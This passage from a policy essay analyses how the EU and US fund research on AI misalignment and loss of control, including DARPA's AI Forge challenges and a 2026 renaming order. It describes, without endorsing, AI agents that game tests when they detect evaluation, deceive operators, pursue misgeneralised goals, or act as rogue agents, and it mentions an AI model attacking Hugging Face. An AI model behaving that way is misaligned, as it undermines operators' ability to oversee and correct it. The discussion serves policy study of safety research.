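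Metzinger accused companies and politicians of "ethics washing", meaning that they staged ethical debates to delay or prevent binding law. Smuha replied that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, that many EU laws already applied to AI, and that the same group had gone on to recommend that the EU explore binding rules. Later events support her on the main point, because the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act bans some forms of the citizen scoring that Metzinger had wanted to rule out, and restricts the use of live facial recognition by police. He has a better case on research, because the experts had proposed 720 university chairs in AI ethics and the Commission left the idea out of its 2020 policy paper on AI. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and a fellow member, Mark Coeckelbergh, welcomed the policy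 paper's continued emphasis on trustworthiness but concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "a fig leaf".

### "Trustworthy AI" as a research label

The Commission endorsed the guidelines on the day they came out. Its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) noted that companies and other interested parties had welcomed the practical guidance. Researchers soon adopted the vocabulary. TAILOR, a network of AI laboratories that the EU began to fund in 2020, made trustworthy AI its subject. An entry in its handbook, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, credits the guidelines with having "set the stage".

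Horizon Europe used the label from its first year. One of its 2021 calls was titled "Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI", followed by a promise that scientific excellence would boost industrial competitiveness. Energy efficiency fits the label because the seven requirements in the final guidelines include environmental wellbeing alongside safety, privacy and fairness. Projects funded under the call included SAFEXPLAIN, which works on AI for cars, trains and satellites that must meet strict safety rules, and REXASI-PRO, which develops self-driving wheelchairs. Like the 13 American projects of 2023 and 2024, they aim to prevent accidents involving vehicles, and they succeed if an engineer can explain or certify what the machine does. Neither project is designed around a system that works against its operators.

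Officials could have quoted either of two of the seven requirements, "technical robustness and safety" and "human agency and oversight", in a funding call on keeping control of highly capable AI. But the guidelines no longer gave them a reason to write such a call, and applicants tend to copy what the call says.

The vocabulary of trustworthy AI also covers many other topics. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms from NIST's risk framework. The terms included safety, security, bias, fairness, privacy and robustness. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* reports that about 14 percent of the papers, or 322,209, contained at least one of the terms, and that the number of such papers had grown faster than AI research as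 a whole.

The authors then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each term, 650 in all, to see what the words meant there:

- *Safety*: about half the papers used AI to make something else safer, such as construction work or medicine. One trained software to check whether workers were wearing helmets.
- *Security*: again about half applied AI to security problems, usually in computer networks. Eight mentioned the word only in passing, for instance in "food security".
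- *Bias*: nearly two-thirds meant a technical ingredient of every learning algorithm and had nothing to do with discrimination.
- *Reliability*: about a third were about the reliability of things other than AI, including a tunnel-boring machine.

A minister who counted such papers as evidence of progress on AI risk would therefore overcount badly. Highly cited papers may be untypical, as Probasco and colleagues acknowledge, and the search stopped in 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots built on large language models. It also did not look at who had paid for the work. The search used an American list, but that list is close enough to the EU's seven requirements for the warning to apply there too. None of the 13 terms is "control" or "alignment", so the search would have found a paper on loss of control only if the paper also used a word like "safety". *Who Cares About Trust*, a CSET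 follow-up based on which papers cite one another, found that most papers deal with trustworthy AI only in part or in one application.

A funder can use the label "trustworthy AI" for research on misalignment, so the term itself did not prevent the Commission from funding such research. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that also helped pay for Britain's Alignment Project, uses the label for work on misalignment in the most advanced systems. It notes that these systems increasingly act as agents that use tools and plan far ahead. It compares the problem to incomplete legal contracts and to the economists' principal-agent problem, which also describes how Congress controls NSF.

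### How the AI Act names loss of control

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and medical devices. It had no separate regime for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Parliament and the member governments added one during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The final law still aims in part to promote "trustworthy" AI, but it introduces the term "systemic risk" for the most powerful models.

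The definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

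Loss of control appears in the law's recitals but not in the definition or the list of duties. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of a European law without creating duties. Recital 110 lists weapons, hacking and discrimination among the possible risks, together with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The latter is close to the self-improving AI of the 2018 draft. The expert group had put that idea in a footnote and recorded that many members thought it unrealistic. Five years later, elected politicians included a version of it in the recitals.

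### The tender of 2025

The Commission set up an AI Office to enforce these rules, and in spring 2025 the office sought outside help through a tender. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported on 2 May that the tender was open. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme AI risks, put the tender's value at €9,080,000 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

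The AI Office divided the work into six lots, one of which is entirely about loss of control. Four others deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with cyber attacks, with harmful manipulation, and with "sociotechnical" risks such as damage to democratic processes. The sixth pays for software the office can use to test AI agents. For each of the five risks, contractors would hold workshops to model how the harm might occur, and would develop ways to test for it.

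European Commission officials justified the spending in their *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice by citing three articles of the law. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor compliance, Article 92 lets it evaluate models and investigate systemic risks, and Article 93 lets the Commission demand changes to a model or restrict its availability. They called the work "technical assistance for AI safety", although the British and American governments were dropping "safety" from their institutes' names that year.

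In July 2025, while bidding was still open, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers that lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks they must always assess. The term had already appeared in the preamble of the law and then in a contract.

### Does a law make officials bolder?

The sequence fits the idea that officials will openly fund work on an extreme risk once a law names it. Before the AI Act, the Commission had a draft calling for such research but did not fund it under that name. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, it was offering money for work on loss of control. When a law requires an agency to investigate a danger, officials also face more blame for ignoring it, which shifts the balance of blame described in the first section towards funding the work.

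A non-binding statement by legislators seems to have much less effect. In 2018 the European Parliament voted 566 to 47 for negotiations on a treaty against autonomous weapons. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background that the Commission's 2020 policy paper "completely ignores the issue".

Similarly, the American government commissioned an assessment of extinction risk in 2022 because Congress had ordered one. But Britain's alignment fund shows that a law is not necessary if ministers approve. AI also improved a great deal between 2019 and 2025, and governments began to discuss loss of control at international summits in 2023. The Commission might have paid for this work without the Act, though probably from another budget and with more argument. I think the Act mainly affected the form the money took.

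The tender money came from the Digital Europe Programme, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports, and not from Horizon Europe. Under a research grant, scientists choose the question and publish the answer, but under a service contract like this one, the AI Office chooses the question because it needs tests to check companies. The workshops on risk come close to what the experts asked for in 2018, when they wanted to reduce uncertainty about long-term dangers. But a regulator needs tests that work on the models now for sale more than it needs a theory of how to control much more capable systems, which might take ten years to develop and never help in a case against a company.

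The amounts are small too. If the tender were split equally among its lots, the one on loss of control would get about €1.5 million. Britain's alignment fund grew to roughly three times the value of the whole tender. Meanwhile, Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has kept the older "trustworthy AI" label. In 2025 it invited proposals on robust and trustworthy generative AI for robots and factories, a topic similar to those of 2021 but with a newer kind of model.

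The AI Office's latest recruitment also favours enforcement. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced about 40 temporary posts there for 2027, all to strengthen enforcement of the Act. Most are in two units, one for regulation and compliance and one called "AI Safety". The Commission is looking for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The Act allowed it to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, so it needed people who could defend a test result against a company's lawyers.

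## AI Forge: research on misaligned AI paid for as national security

In the United States, a plan for beating other countries at AI opened the way for public research on loss of control. Three senior members of the Trump administration signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). They described a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compared it to the space race. They also wanted breakthroughs in interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping an AI system to its operators' purposes) and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to withstand deliberate attack).

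They recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, lead a research programme on all three with NSF and CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, the reason given was that unpredictable AI systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work. So the research was justified as a way to use AI more as well as to prevent harm.

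In the same plan, the White House asked for money to study some AI risks and told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework.

The plan has no legal force. Breaking Defense counted about 19 recommendations that mention the defence department and noted that the plan only recommends actions. Even so, DARPA announced the programme, AI Forge, within 11 months and justified it by quoting the recommendation in a footnote. Commission officials had cited articles of a law for their tender, whereas DARPA relied on a presidential plan that the next president could discard without asking Congress.

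### Who chose the challenges

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight companies that build the most advanced models, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on 15 research challenges, five for each of the three subjects, which DARPA published on 1 June in *AI Forge*, a guide for applicants. *AI Forge* also credits advice from NSF and CAISI and conversations with people who wrote the Action Plan. It lists no members of Congress, civil society groups or university researchers at the workshop, although university researchers are meant to do the work.

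DARPA argues that the challenges need public money because they bring no quick commercial return. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, made the same case at a conference in August, telling researchers that "the market will not solve this organically" (Marge 2026, *Frontier AI for National Security*). Some of NSF's safe AI grantees had made a similar argument a year earlier.

But the companies also have something to gain. On its *AI Forge* programme page, DARPA offers them a way to "expand national security credibility" and to help shape how the government verifies the next generation of AI systems. A company that helps choose the tests could favour ones its own products are likely to pass. According to Marge's slides, the companies sit on a scientific advisory board, while a governing council led by DARPA, with NSF as co-lead, approves projects.

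### How a project gets its money

DARPA first asked universities what they could do. Its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, with several awards annually. Nearly 130 universities replied.

*About AI Forge*, on the site that the company GovSignals runs for the programme, gives the rules for applicants. A university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge in each cycle. Riverside Research, which administers the programme, passes the abstracts to the governing council. The council invites some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners, and Riverside Research then signs subcontracts with them. The published steps do not include a panel of outside scientists like those that advise NSF.

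In the first cycle, a project could receive at most $1.5 million, plus computing power and access to models. Five such projects would cost $7.5 million, compared with the $10 million a year that NSF offered for safe AI in 2023. Projects would also have to finish in 12 months, whereas NSF's grants ran for about three years. In a year, a team can test a way of monitoring an agent, but developing a theory of why training produces unintended aims could take much longer.

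The rules also limit who can take part. Only American universities and military academies can lead projects, and lead investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers need the government's approval before the pitch stage. Funding research as national security can therefore exclude scientists whose subject qualifies.

The results, on the other hand, should be easy to share, because DARPA wants teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences. A Chinese laboratory could presumably use a control method that AI Forge had paid for. This fits poorly with the goal of American dominance, but it is good for safety, because a loss of control anywhere could harm everyone. Since the awards are subcontracts, the 2017 law on NSF's public abstracts probably doesn't cover them, and outsiders will depend on what the forum publishes.

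By late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, the forum's first cycle had closed, and the forum listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. In late November its home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, showed a revised set of nine challenges but named no funded project, and it still gave 23 October as the date for a new schedule. The available evidence therefore shows what DARPA asked for, but outsiders cannot yet compare that with what scientists did.

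### What DARPA wrote about misaligned systems

DARPA distinguishes two ways an AI system can end up with the wrong aim. In goal misspecification, the trainers reward the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, they reward the right thing, but the system learns a different aim that happened to earn the same reward.

Suppose trainers reward an AI dispatcher for sending fuel to whichever unit asks for it. In every training exercise, the unit that asks is also the one closest to the front. The dispatcher may learn to send fuel to the unit closest to the front, which earns a perfect score. Then, in a real operation, a field hospital in the rear asks for fuel, and the dispatcher plans an excellent route to the front instead. It can still plan well in the new situation, but it is not pursuing the aim its trainers intended. More exercises of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. If the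 trainers had instead rewarded the number of deliveries recorded, and the dispatcher had learned to record deliveries that never happened, that would have been misspecification.

In its challenge on containing AI agents, DARPA uses "internal misalignment" for cases where an agent's "learned goals diverge from operator intent". NSF's 2023 phrase for much the same thing, "competently achieving unintended objectives", was less direct. DARPA wants researchers to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy, as the UK institute's control team does. DARPA gives the example of an AI scientist that shows "rogue behavior" and could cause physical or digital harm. Broadly, the research would limit what an agent can reach, require approval for its riskiest actions, and check others afterwards. DARPA concedes that approving every action in advance would be too slow.

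Another challenge, on predicting how agents will perform, comes closest to the invented project from the first section. DARPA warns that capable agents can "game" a test once they learn they are being tested. It asks for tests that change over time, experiments that probe for "deception and goal drift", and estimates of the risk of "rare but catastrophic failures". A group that wanted to study whether an AI system behaves differently when its operators are watching could apply under this challenge without disguising its purpose.

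The four questions can be put to all three subjects.

| Question | Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm does it name? | Failures that operators cannot explain or trace | Agents that depart from their operators' intent, leak secrets or act on their own | Attackers who corrupt training data, probe for weaknesses or take over agents |
| Which systems does it study? | Large models and agents that plan and use tools | Agents and the models they run on | Large models, groups of agents, and systems that keep learning in use |
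| Would its result hold if the AI were itself the danger? | Possibly, if a deceptive system could not distort the explanation | Yes by design for containment; partly for the rest | Partly, for example in finding hidden behaviour |
| What counts as success? | An operator can predict, trace and audit what the system does | The system stays within limits, and people can redirect or pause it | The system keeps doing its job under attack |

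On the first three questions, AI Forge comes much closer to catastrophic risk than NSF's safe AI grants did, because most of those grants funded work on vehicles and other machines.

Some of the challenges are weaker than their wording suggests. For instance, DARPA wants models that recognise when they are uncertain and stop to ask a person for help. This would catch many mistakes, but it might not catch the dispatcher, which could be confident about where the fuel should go. Containment is more promising here because it does not rely on what the system reports about itself.

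CAISI's role in AI Forge is odd because it is helping to guide research on deceptive agents, even though its own tests must focus on "demonstrable risks".

### Missions and dominance

DARPA begins the guide by discussing AI systems entering "warfighting functions". It wants systems that act faster than people can traditionally oversee, and says the programme should ensure "American AI dominance". It also hopes the research will speed up the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies. Some of this language may be there to satisfy overseers, like the language applicants add to their abstracts, and a team could ignore all of it and still study deceptive agents properly.

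The wording matters more where it defines a research problem. DARPA asks for containment "without degrading mission effectiveness" and for interventions that do not disrupt fast-paced operations. A team might find that no limits can contain a certain kind of agent without making it less effective, and that nobody should deploy it. That would be one of the most valuable results for preventing a catastrophe, but it would not meet the challenge as DARPA wrote it.

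The clearest case is the challenge on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use. Such a system may behave differently after its makers have tested it, which could undermine any earlier finding that it was safe. In the guide, DARPA "takes the position" that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks. It asks only how to protect such systems from attackers, so a researcher who doubts the benefits has nothing to apply for under that challenge.

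NSF's language has shifted in a similar way. Its 2023 programme excluded research on adversaries and projects that mainly improved performance. In AI Forge, a third of the first 15 challenges are about adversaries. In NSF's announcement, Erwin Gianchandani, who leads its technology directorate, promised "advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. The White House had already proposed a deep cut to that directorate's budget, so its staff had good reason to stress work that the administration likes.

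In the revised challenges, three of the four guiding questions now mention missions, but one new challenge is to control AI agents that do research and run experiments on their own. Marge's slides had already listed "recursive self-improvement" among the highlights of models released in February 2026. Many of the EU's experts thought self-improving AI was unrealistic in 2019, but an American defence agency now treats controlling automated research as a practical problem.

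AI Forge therefore stays close to misalignment as a subject, at least on paper, but the purpose of the research and the definition of success have shifted. Success means a system that an operator can rely on.

### Dangers that an obedient system leaves

If researchers solved every challenge, operators could see why an agent acts, stop it when it goes wrong and rely on it under attack. But at least two catastrophic risks would remain.

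One risk is a race between states. If two rival armies field agents that act faster than people can follow, the agents could turn a border incident into a war even if each does just what its commanders intended. The Action Plan treats winning the race as the goal, and none of the 15 challenges is about how rival systems might escalate a crisis. Better control could even speed up a race, since commanders deploy systems sooner when they trust them more. It could also slow one down if governments used shared tests to check each other's systems, but that would take diplomacy, which AI Forge does not pay for.

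Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, saw a milder version of this problem. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a CNAS commentary on the plan, he supported an American lead but warned that publicly calling for "dominance" would worry the allies Washington hoped would build on American technology.

The other risk is an obedient system with a dangerous operator. DARPA defines control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which in the challenges usually means the operator's intent. That operator could be an official who orders AI agents to help seize power or attack civilians, orders that human soldiers sometimes refuse. DARPA wants systems to ask for guidance when stakes are high, but they would be asking the person who gave the order. Successful control research could increase this risk by removing some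 of the unreliability that now discourages people from giving AI such tasks.

It would be unreasonable to expect one small programme to cover everything, and laws, courts and treaties are better tools than computer science against a lawless operator. But ministers or legislators could wrongly cite a programme with "control" in its title as proof that they had dealt with catastrophic AI risk in general.

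### Protection or distortion

Supporters of AI Forge see the security label as a way to get the research used. People who reposted Marge's invitation on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, called the groundwork "a crucial step to ensure alignment research gets deployed" in government and the military (*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*). The word "alignment" appears in none of DARPA's headings.

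Several policy groups had welcomed the underlying idea in 2025. The Institute for Law & AI wrote in its commentary that each of the interpretability actions in Trump's AI plan seemed useful for the security of advanced AI. Bill Anderson-Samways of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued in its reactions to the plan that military systems in particular must not fail unexpectedly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, described the investment in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan and saw many of its provisions as part of a growing bipartisan consensus.

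That consensus is the best argument for labeling this research national security. The label makes a scandal less likely without changing the experiment. Supporters can ask a politician who mocks research on AI that deceives its operators whether soldiers should go to war with such a system. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute, but it is inviting proposals for research on such deception.

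Named critics have mostly objected to things other than AI Forge. Insurance Journal (2025) carried an objection that the Action Plan did not address how artificial general intelligence and superintelligence would make AI harder to understand. DARPA partly answers this in its guide by promising groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". In a warning about the UK institute, Heidy Khlaaf said that superficial checks in the name of security would get military systems approved too early. This applies more directly to AI Forge, because DARPA wants evidence that certification officials can use to authorise deployment, and the companies that would supply the systems helped to choose the problems. The projects have yet to report, so it is unclear whether their checks will be superficial.

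Schmidt Sciences spends private money and has no missions to support, so it can begin its research agenda by asking what it means for a model to be misaligned and how misaligned today's models are. The agenda also describes systems that satisfy their training metrics but depart from what people intended when conditions change, which is how the dispatcher failed. A scientist funded by Schmidt Sciences could pursue these questions without showing that the answers would help anyone deploy the model. Under AI Forge, the same scientist would have to connect the work to an operator's needs and produce a demonstration within a year.

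## The 2026 order to call all AI "Super Intelligence"

DARPA can invite research on rogue AI agents partly because it labels the work national security. On 29 September 2026, President Trump changed the government's name for the technology. Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

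*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) calls the phrase "an existing term of art". AI developers use "superintelligence", usually as one word, for a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a company founder who defines it as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". Much of the worry about human extinction concerns systems of that kind. Trump applied one of the field's most alarming words to all AI and meant it as praise, whereas officials in the earlier American and British cases removed a word associated with danger from an institute's name. He had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made AI sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

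### What agencies must write

The order covers official letters, public statements, websites, reports, policies and other documents that are not statutes. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a web page that tracks how the order is working out, quotes its strictest clause, under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". But Trump set no date for the switch, and agencies need to comply only as far as the law permits.

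He also left existing regulations, contracts and grants alone, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). NSF's safe AI awards of 2023 and 2024 can therefore keep their wording. The State Department extended the new term to emails, speeches and official titles but preserved legal language and historical records, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*. However, the White House fact sheet on the order refers to the Biden administration's "SI policies", as Inside the Suits noted.

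Because a president can choose the words in an agency's letters but cannot amend a statute, Trump defined Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* gives that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Congress set no minimum level of ability, so even the tiny speed-setting network in the Nebraska example would probably count as Super Intelligence. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has separate rules for the most powerful models.

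Trump gave Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition in draft legislation. According to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, Kratsios also had to consider changes to existing AI laws. By early December the White House had apparently published no draft, and Giella, writing eight days after the deadline, still used the old definition to explain the term. Kratsios may have met the deadline privately, since he has to submit the draft only to the president.

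Wiley Rein expects the draft to affect the laws that authorise AI research at NSF and the Energy Department and AI standards work at NIST. Congress would have to pass it, and Representative Ted Lieu has promised that from next year Congress will not call AI "SI", except for a leading language model that has reached or come close to superintelligence.

### What funders did with the word

NSF renamed its AI web page *Super Intelligence* and added a notice that it "is working to update its communications". It now dates its investment in "super intelligence research" to the early 1960s and puts its spending at more than $700 million a year. But the page's "Find funding in SI" link leads to a search for "artificial intelligence", and NSF still lists its National AI Research Institutes under their old name. In the introduction, NSF promises discoveries, a trained workforce and American competitiveness,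 and does not mention risk.

Since the order, the Energy Department has announced awards under its Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up science, and presented them as advancing "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Giella found that half of the 12 Office of Science projects on the list still included the term "AI", such as AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS). The scientists probably named their projects before the order, and the department relabelled only its own announcement. Nothing suggests that the new word changed what anyone studied, but these projects use AI as a tool, so they are weak evidence about research on its dangers.

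There is less evidence about new solicitations. Wiley Rein expects agencies to start using "SI" in them, and NIST has posted a notice much like NSF's. AI Forge still used "AI" in its name and on its home page in late November, but a contractor runs that site and the order binds only agencies. The order does not tell scientists which word to use, but applicants tend to copy the funder's wording, so solicitations matter most.

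### Studying systems that outperform people

Suppose the university group from the first section finishes its project and takes up the harder problem of how people could supervise a system that outperforms them at nearly everything, including deception. Before the order, the group could call this "oversight of superintelligence" and specialists would have known which systems it meant, but the word now has several meanings.

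| Who uses it | What the term covers |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies, under the order | Everything that the law calls AI |
| AI developers | Hypothetical systems that go beyond human abilities |
| Ted Lieu, on how Congress will use "SI" | Leading language models at or near that level |
| California's state agencies | Nothing new: Governor Gavin Newsom ordered them to keep "artificial intelligence" |

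A scientist with grants from both NSF and a California agency might therefore have to use different terms for the same experiment in each grant. Federal officials have a worse problem, because the order turns the sentence "AI may one day become superintelligence" into "Super Intelligence may one day become superintelligence". Spelling doesn't reliably separate the two meanings, because journalists already write Trump's term as one word.

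This probably does little harm in peer review. Reviewers are specialists, and the group can replace one word with a longer description, such as "systems that exceed expert performance in most fields". The group's first project would need no change, since it studies models that already exist.

The confusion is more likely to affect people who read only titles and totals. If NSF reports that it spends $700 million a year on Super Intelligence, a member of Congress who uses the word in Lieu's sense might conclude that the agency is building superhuman systems or spending heavily on controlling them. Neither conclusion would be accurate, because NSF's total covers a mix of AI work.

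Suppose an agency has 1,000 AI awards, five of which concern systems beyond human ability. Under the old usage, a search for "superintelligence" might find eight awards, four of them relevant. If every abstract adopts the new term, a search for it finds all 1,000, and the reader must go through about 200 abstracts for each relevant one. A sympathetic official will struggle to find out whether the agency funds this research. The researchers also gain some protection they did not ask for, because a hostile committee aide will have the same trouble finding a project to ridicule.

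### Trump's shift and the company accord

Trump's public view of extreme AI risk changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, he said he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position", according to Inside the Suits. On 4 December he praised the new name but said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and people had to be "a little bit careful", according to Giella.

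He has acknowledged some danger but accepted little regulation. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The same preference shaped the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety controls for the most advanced models. Company leaders signed it on the day of the order. Stanciuc lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman. At the event, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

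On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors will need ways to test for misalignment, which could increase demand for the research that AI Forge and the British fund pay for. But under the accord companies pay for the audits, and none of the leaders Trump named to the force runs a civilian research agency.

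### The Democrats' bills and public opinion

Six days before the order, independent senator Bernie Sanders and Democratic representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders wanted the subject in the midterm campaign and told reporters that candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu (2026), *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). In early December he called AI a "national emergency".

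The order complicates their campaign because a ban on superintelligence now sounds like a ban on all AI in the government's terms. The problem is smaller in law, since a bill can define its own terms. According to Reason magazine, in November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. Trump's renaming doesn't make that term ambiguous, because it describes what a system does, and a researcher could use it for the same reason.

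Less radical Democrats are also writing bills about extreme risks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Democrats lead all three, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, co-sponsors the SAFE AI Act. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They also think Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a model's release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

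Officials who warn about losing control of AI can also quote industry executives, which makes them harder to dismiss as cranks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement.

Public opinion offers weaker support. In October the polling centre AP-NORC reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. That helps a funder justify safety research in general, but it is poor evidence of demand for research on extinction, because people can dislike the speed of AI because of jobs, schools or electricity bills. The only vote Trump cited for his new term was on his own social network, where his followers chose only between two names, "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first received 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

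### Does naming extreme risk cost a funder less?

In the first section's made-up example, a self-protective official had an expected gain of 0.5 from approving a risky project and an expected loss of 2. If talk of extreme risk in both parties halves the chance of a scandal, from 0.02 to 0.01, the expected loss falls to 1, and the official still rejects the project. But suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that an AI disaster leads a committee to ask why the agency funded nothing on the subject, with a loss of 100, the same as from a scandal. Approving the project then avoids an expected loss of 1, which raises the gain to 1.5, and the official approves it. Blame for inaction can therefore matter more than political tolerance for talk of extreme risk. The risk of such blame has probably grown since OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face in July.

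Naming extreme risk now seems unlikely to draw much criticism from Democrats. Their bills go further than any research programme, and a member who wants to block dangerous models can hardly mock a grant for detecting them. Democrats might object if an agency funded this work instead of research on bias or jobs.

With Republicans, the political risk depends on what the research seems to support. DARPA published its AI Forge challenges three months before Trump's "hoax" remark, and the remark did not end the programme. This administration therefore accepted research on misaligned systems, when it was labelled as security work, before the president changed his tone. Research that points towards licensing, a pause or an international regulator would be riskier. On 23 September, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain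 innovation, according to Wiley Rein. Trump has also labelled anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy", though no public evidence shows that a scientist has lost a grant for using the term.

From January, NSF programme officers will have to deal with both parties. Democrats will lead the committees that write the agency's budget, while political appointees who answer to Trump will still be able to stop individual grants.

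## Searches of public grant records for suspect words

Politicians of either party can look for grants they dislike without requesting records from an agency. USAspending.gov, the federal government's public spending database, lists each NSF award with its recipient, cost and a description usually taken from the award abstract, and anyone can download all of the data. An aide draws up a list of suspect words, runs a short program that flags every description containing one, and discards the matches that look accidental. The politician publishes the remaining grants as a list of bad ones, with their total cost. An agency run by the politician's allies can then use the list to decide which grants to end.

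The "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described in 1984 depended on an outsider noticing something odd. A few aides can now flag thousands of grants with a keyword search.

### A programme with "trust" in its name

In 2021 and 2022 NSF awarded about $39 million under Trust and Authenticity in Communications Systems, a programme also called Track F. Teams at universities and nonprofits built tools, many of them using AI, to help journalists, online platforms and the public deal with misinformation. On 6 February 2024 the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report whose title accused NSF of funding automated censorship and trying to cover it up. The staff described the products as "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools", according to a reposted news story, *How the Government Used ‘Track F’ to Fund Censorship Tools* (2024). In the same story, an NSF spokesman denied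 hiding the programme. Jim Jordan, the committee's Republican chair, subpoenaed NSF the day the report came out for records it had not handed over (Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024)).

Jordan's staff had little need for a word search, because NSF had announced the programme and its winners. They wanted documents that the public couldn't see. One of the most damaging, a University of Michigan team's notes for a pitch, described the team's service as a way for platforms to pass the difficult responsibility of censorship to outsiders, which scientists are unlikely to write in an abstract.

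Democrats on the House Science Committee, including Zoe Lofgren and Valerie Foushee, accused Jordan of intimidating scientists and pointed out that their committee had exclusive jurisdiction over NSF (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (2024)). Eight weeks earlier, Lofgren and Foushee had signed the letter criticising NIST's plan for AI safety grants. Party loyalty explains some of the difference, but they had asked NIST for a fair competition, whereas Jordan objected to the subject NSF had chosen.

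A year later Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban federal money for disinformation research and for Track F. The bill would also defund Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, an NSF programme that pays for work on cryptography and hardware security as well as on manipulated messages (congress.wiki, 2025). Massie was ready to abolish the whole programme despite its name, probably because of the small part that dealt with online speech. The bill had not moved in the nine months after its introduction.

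### What Cruz's staff searched for

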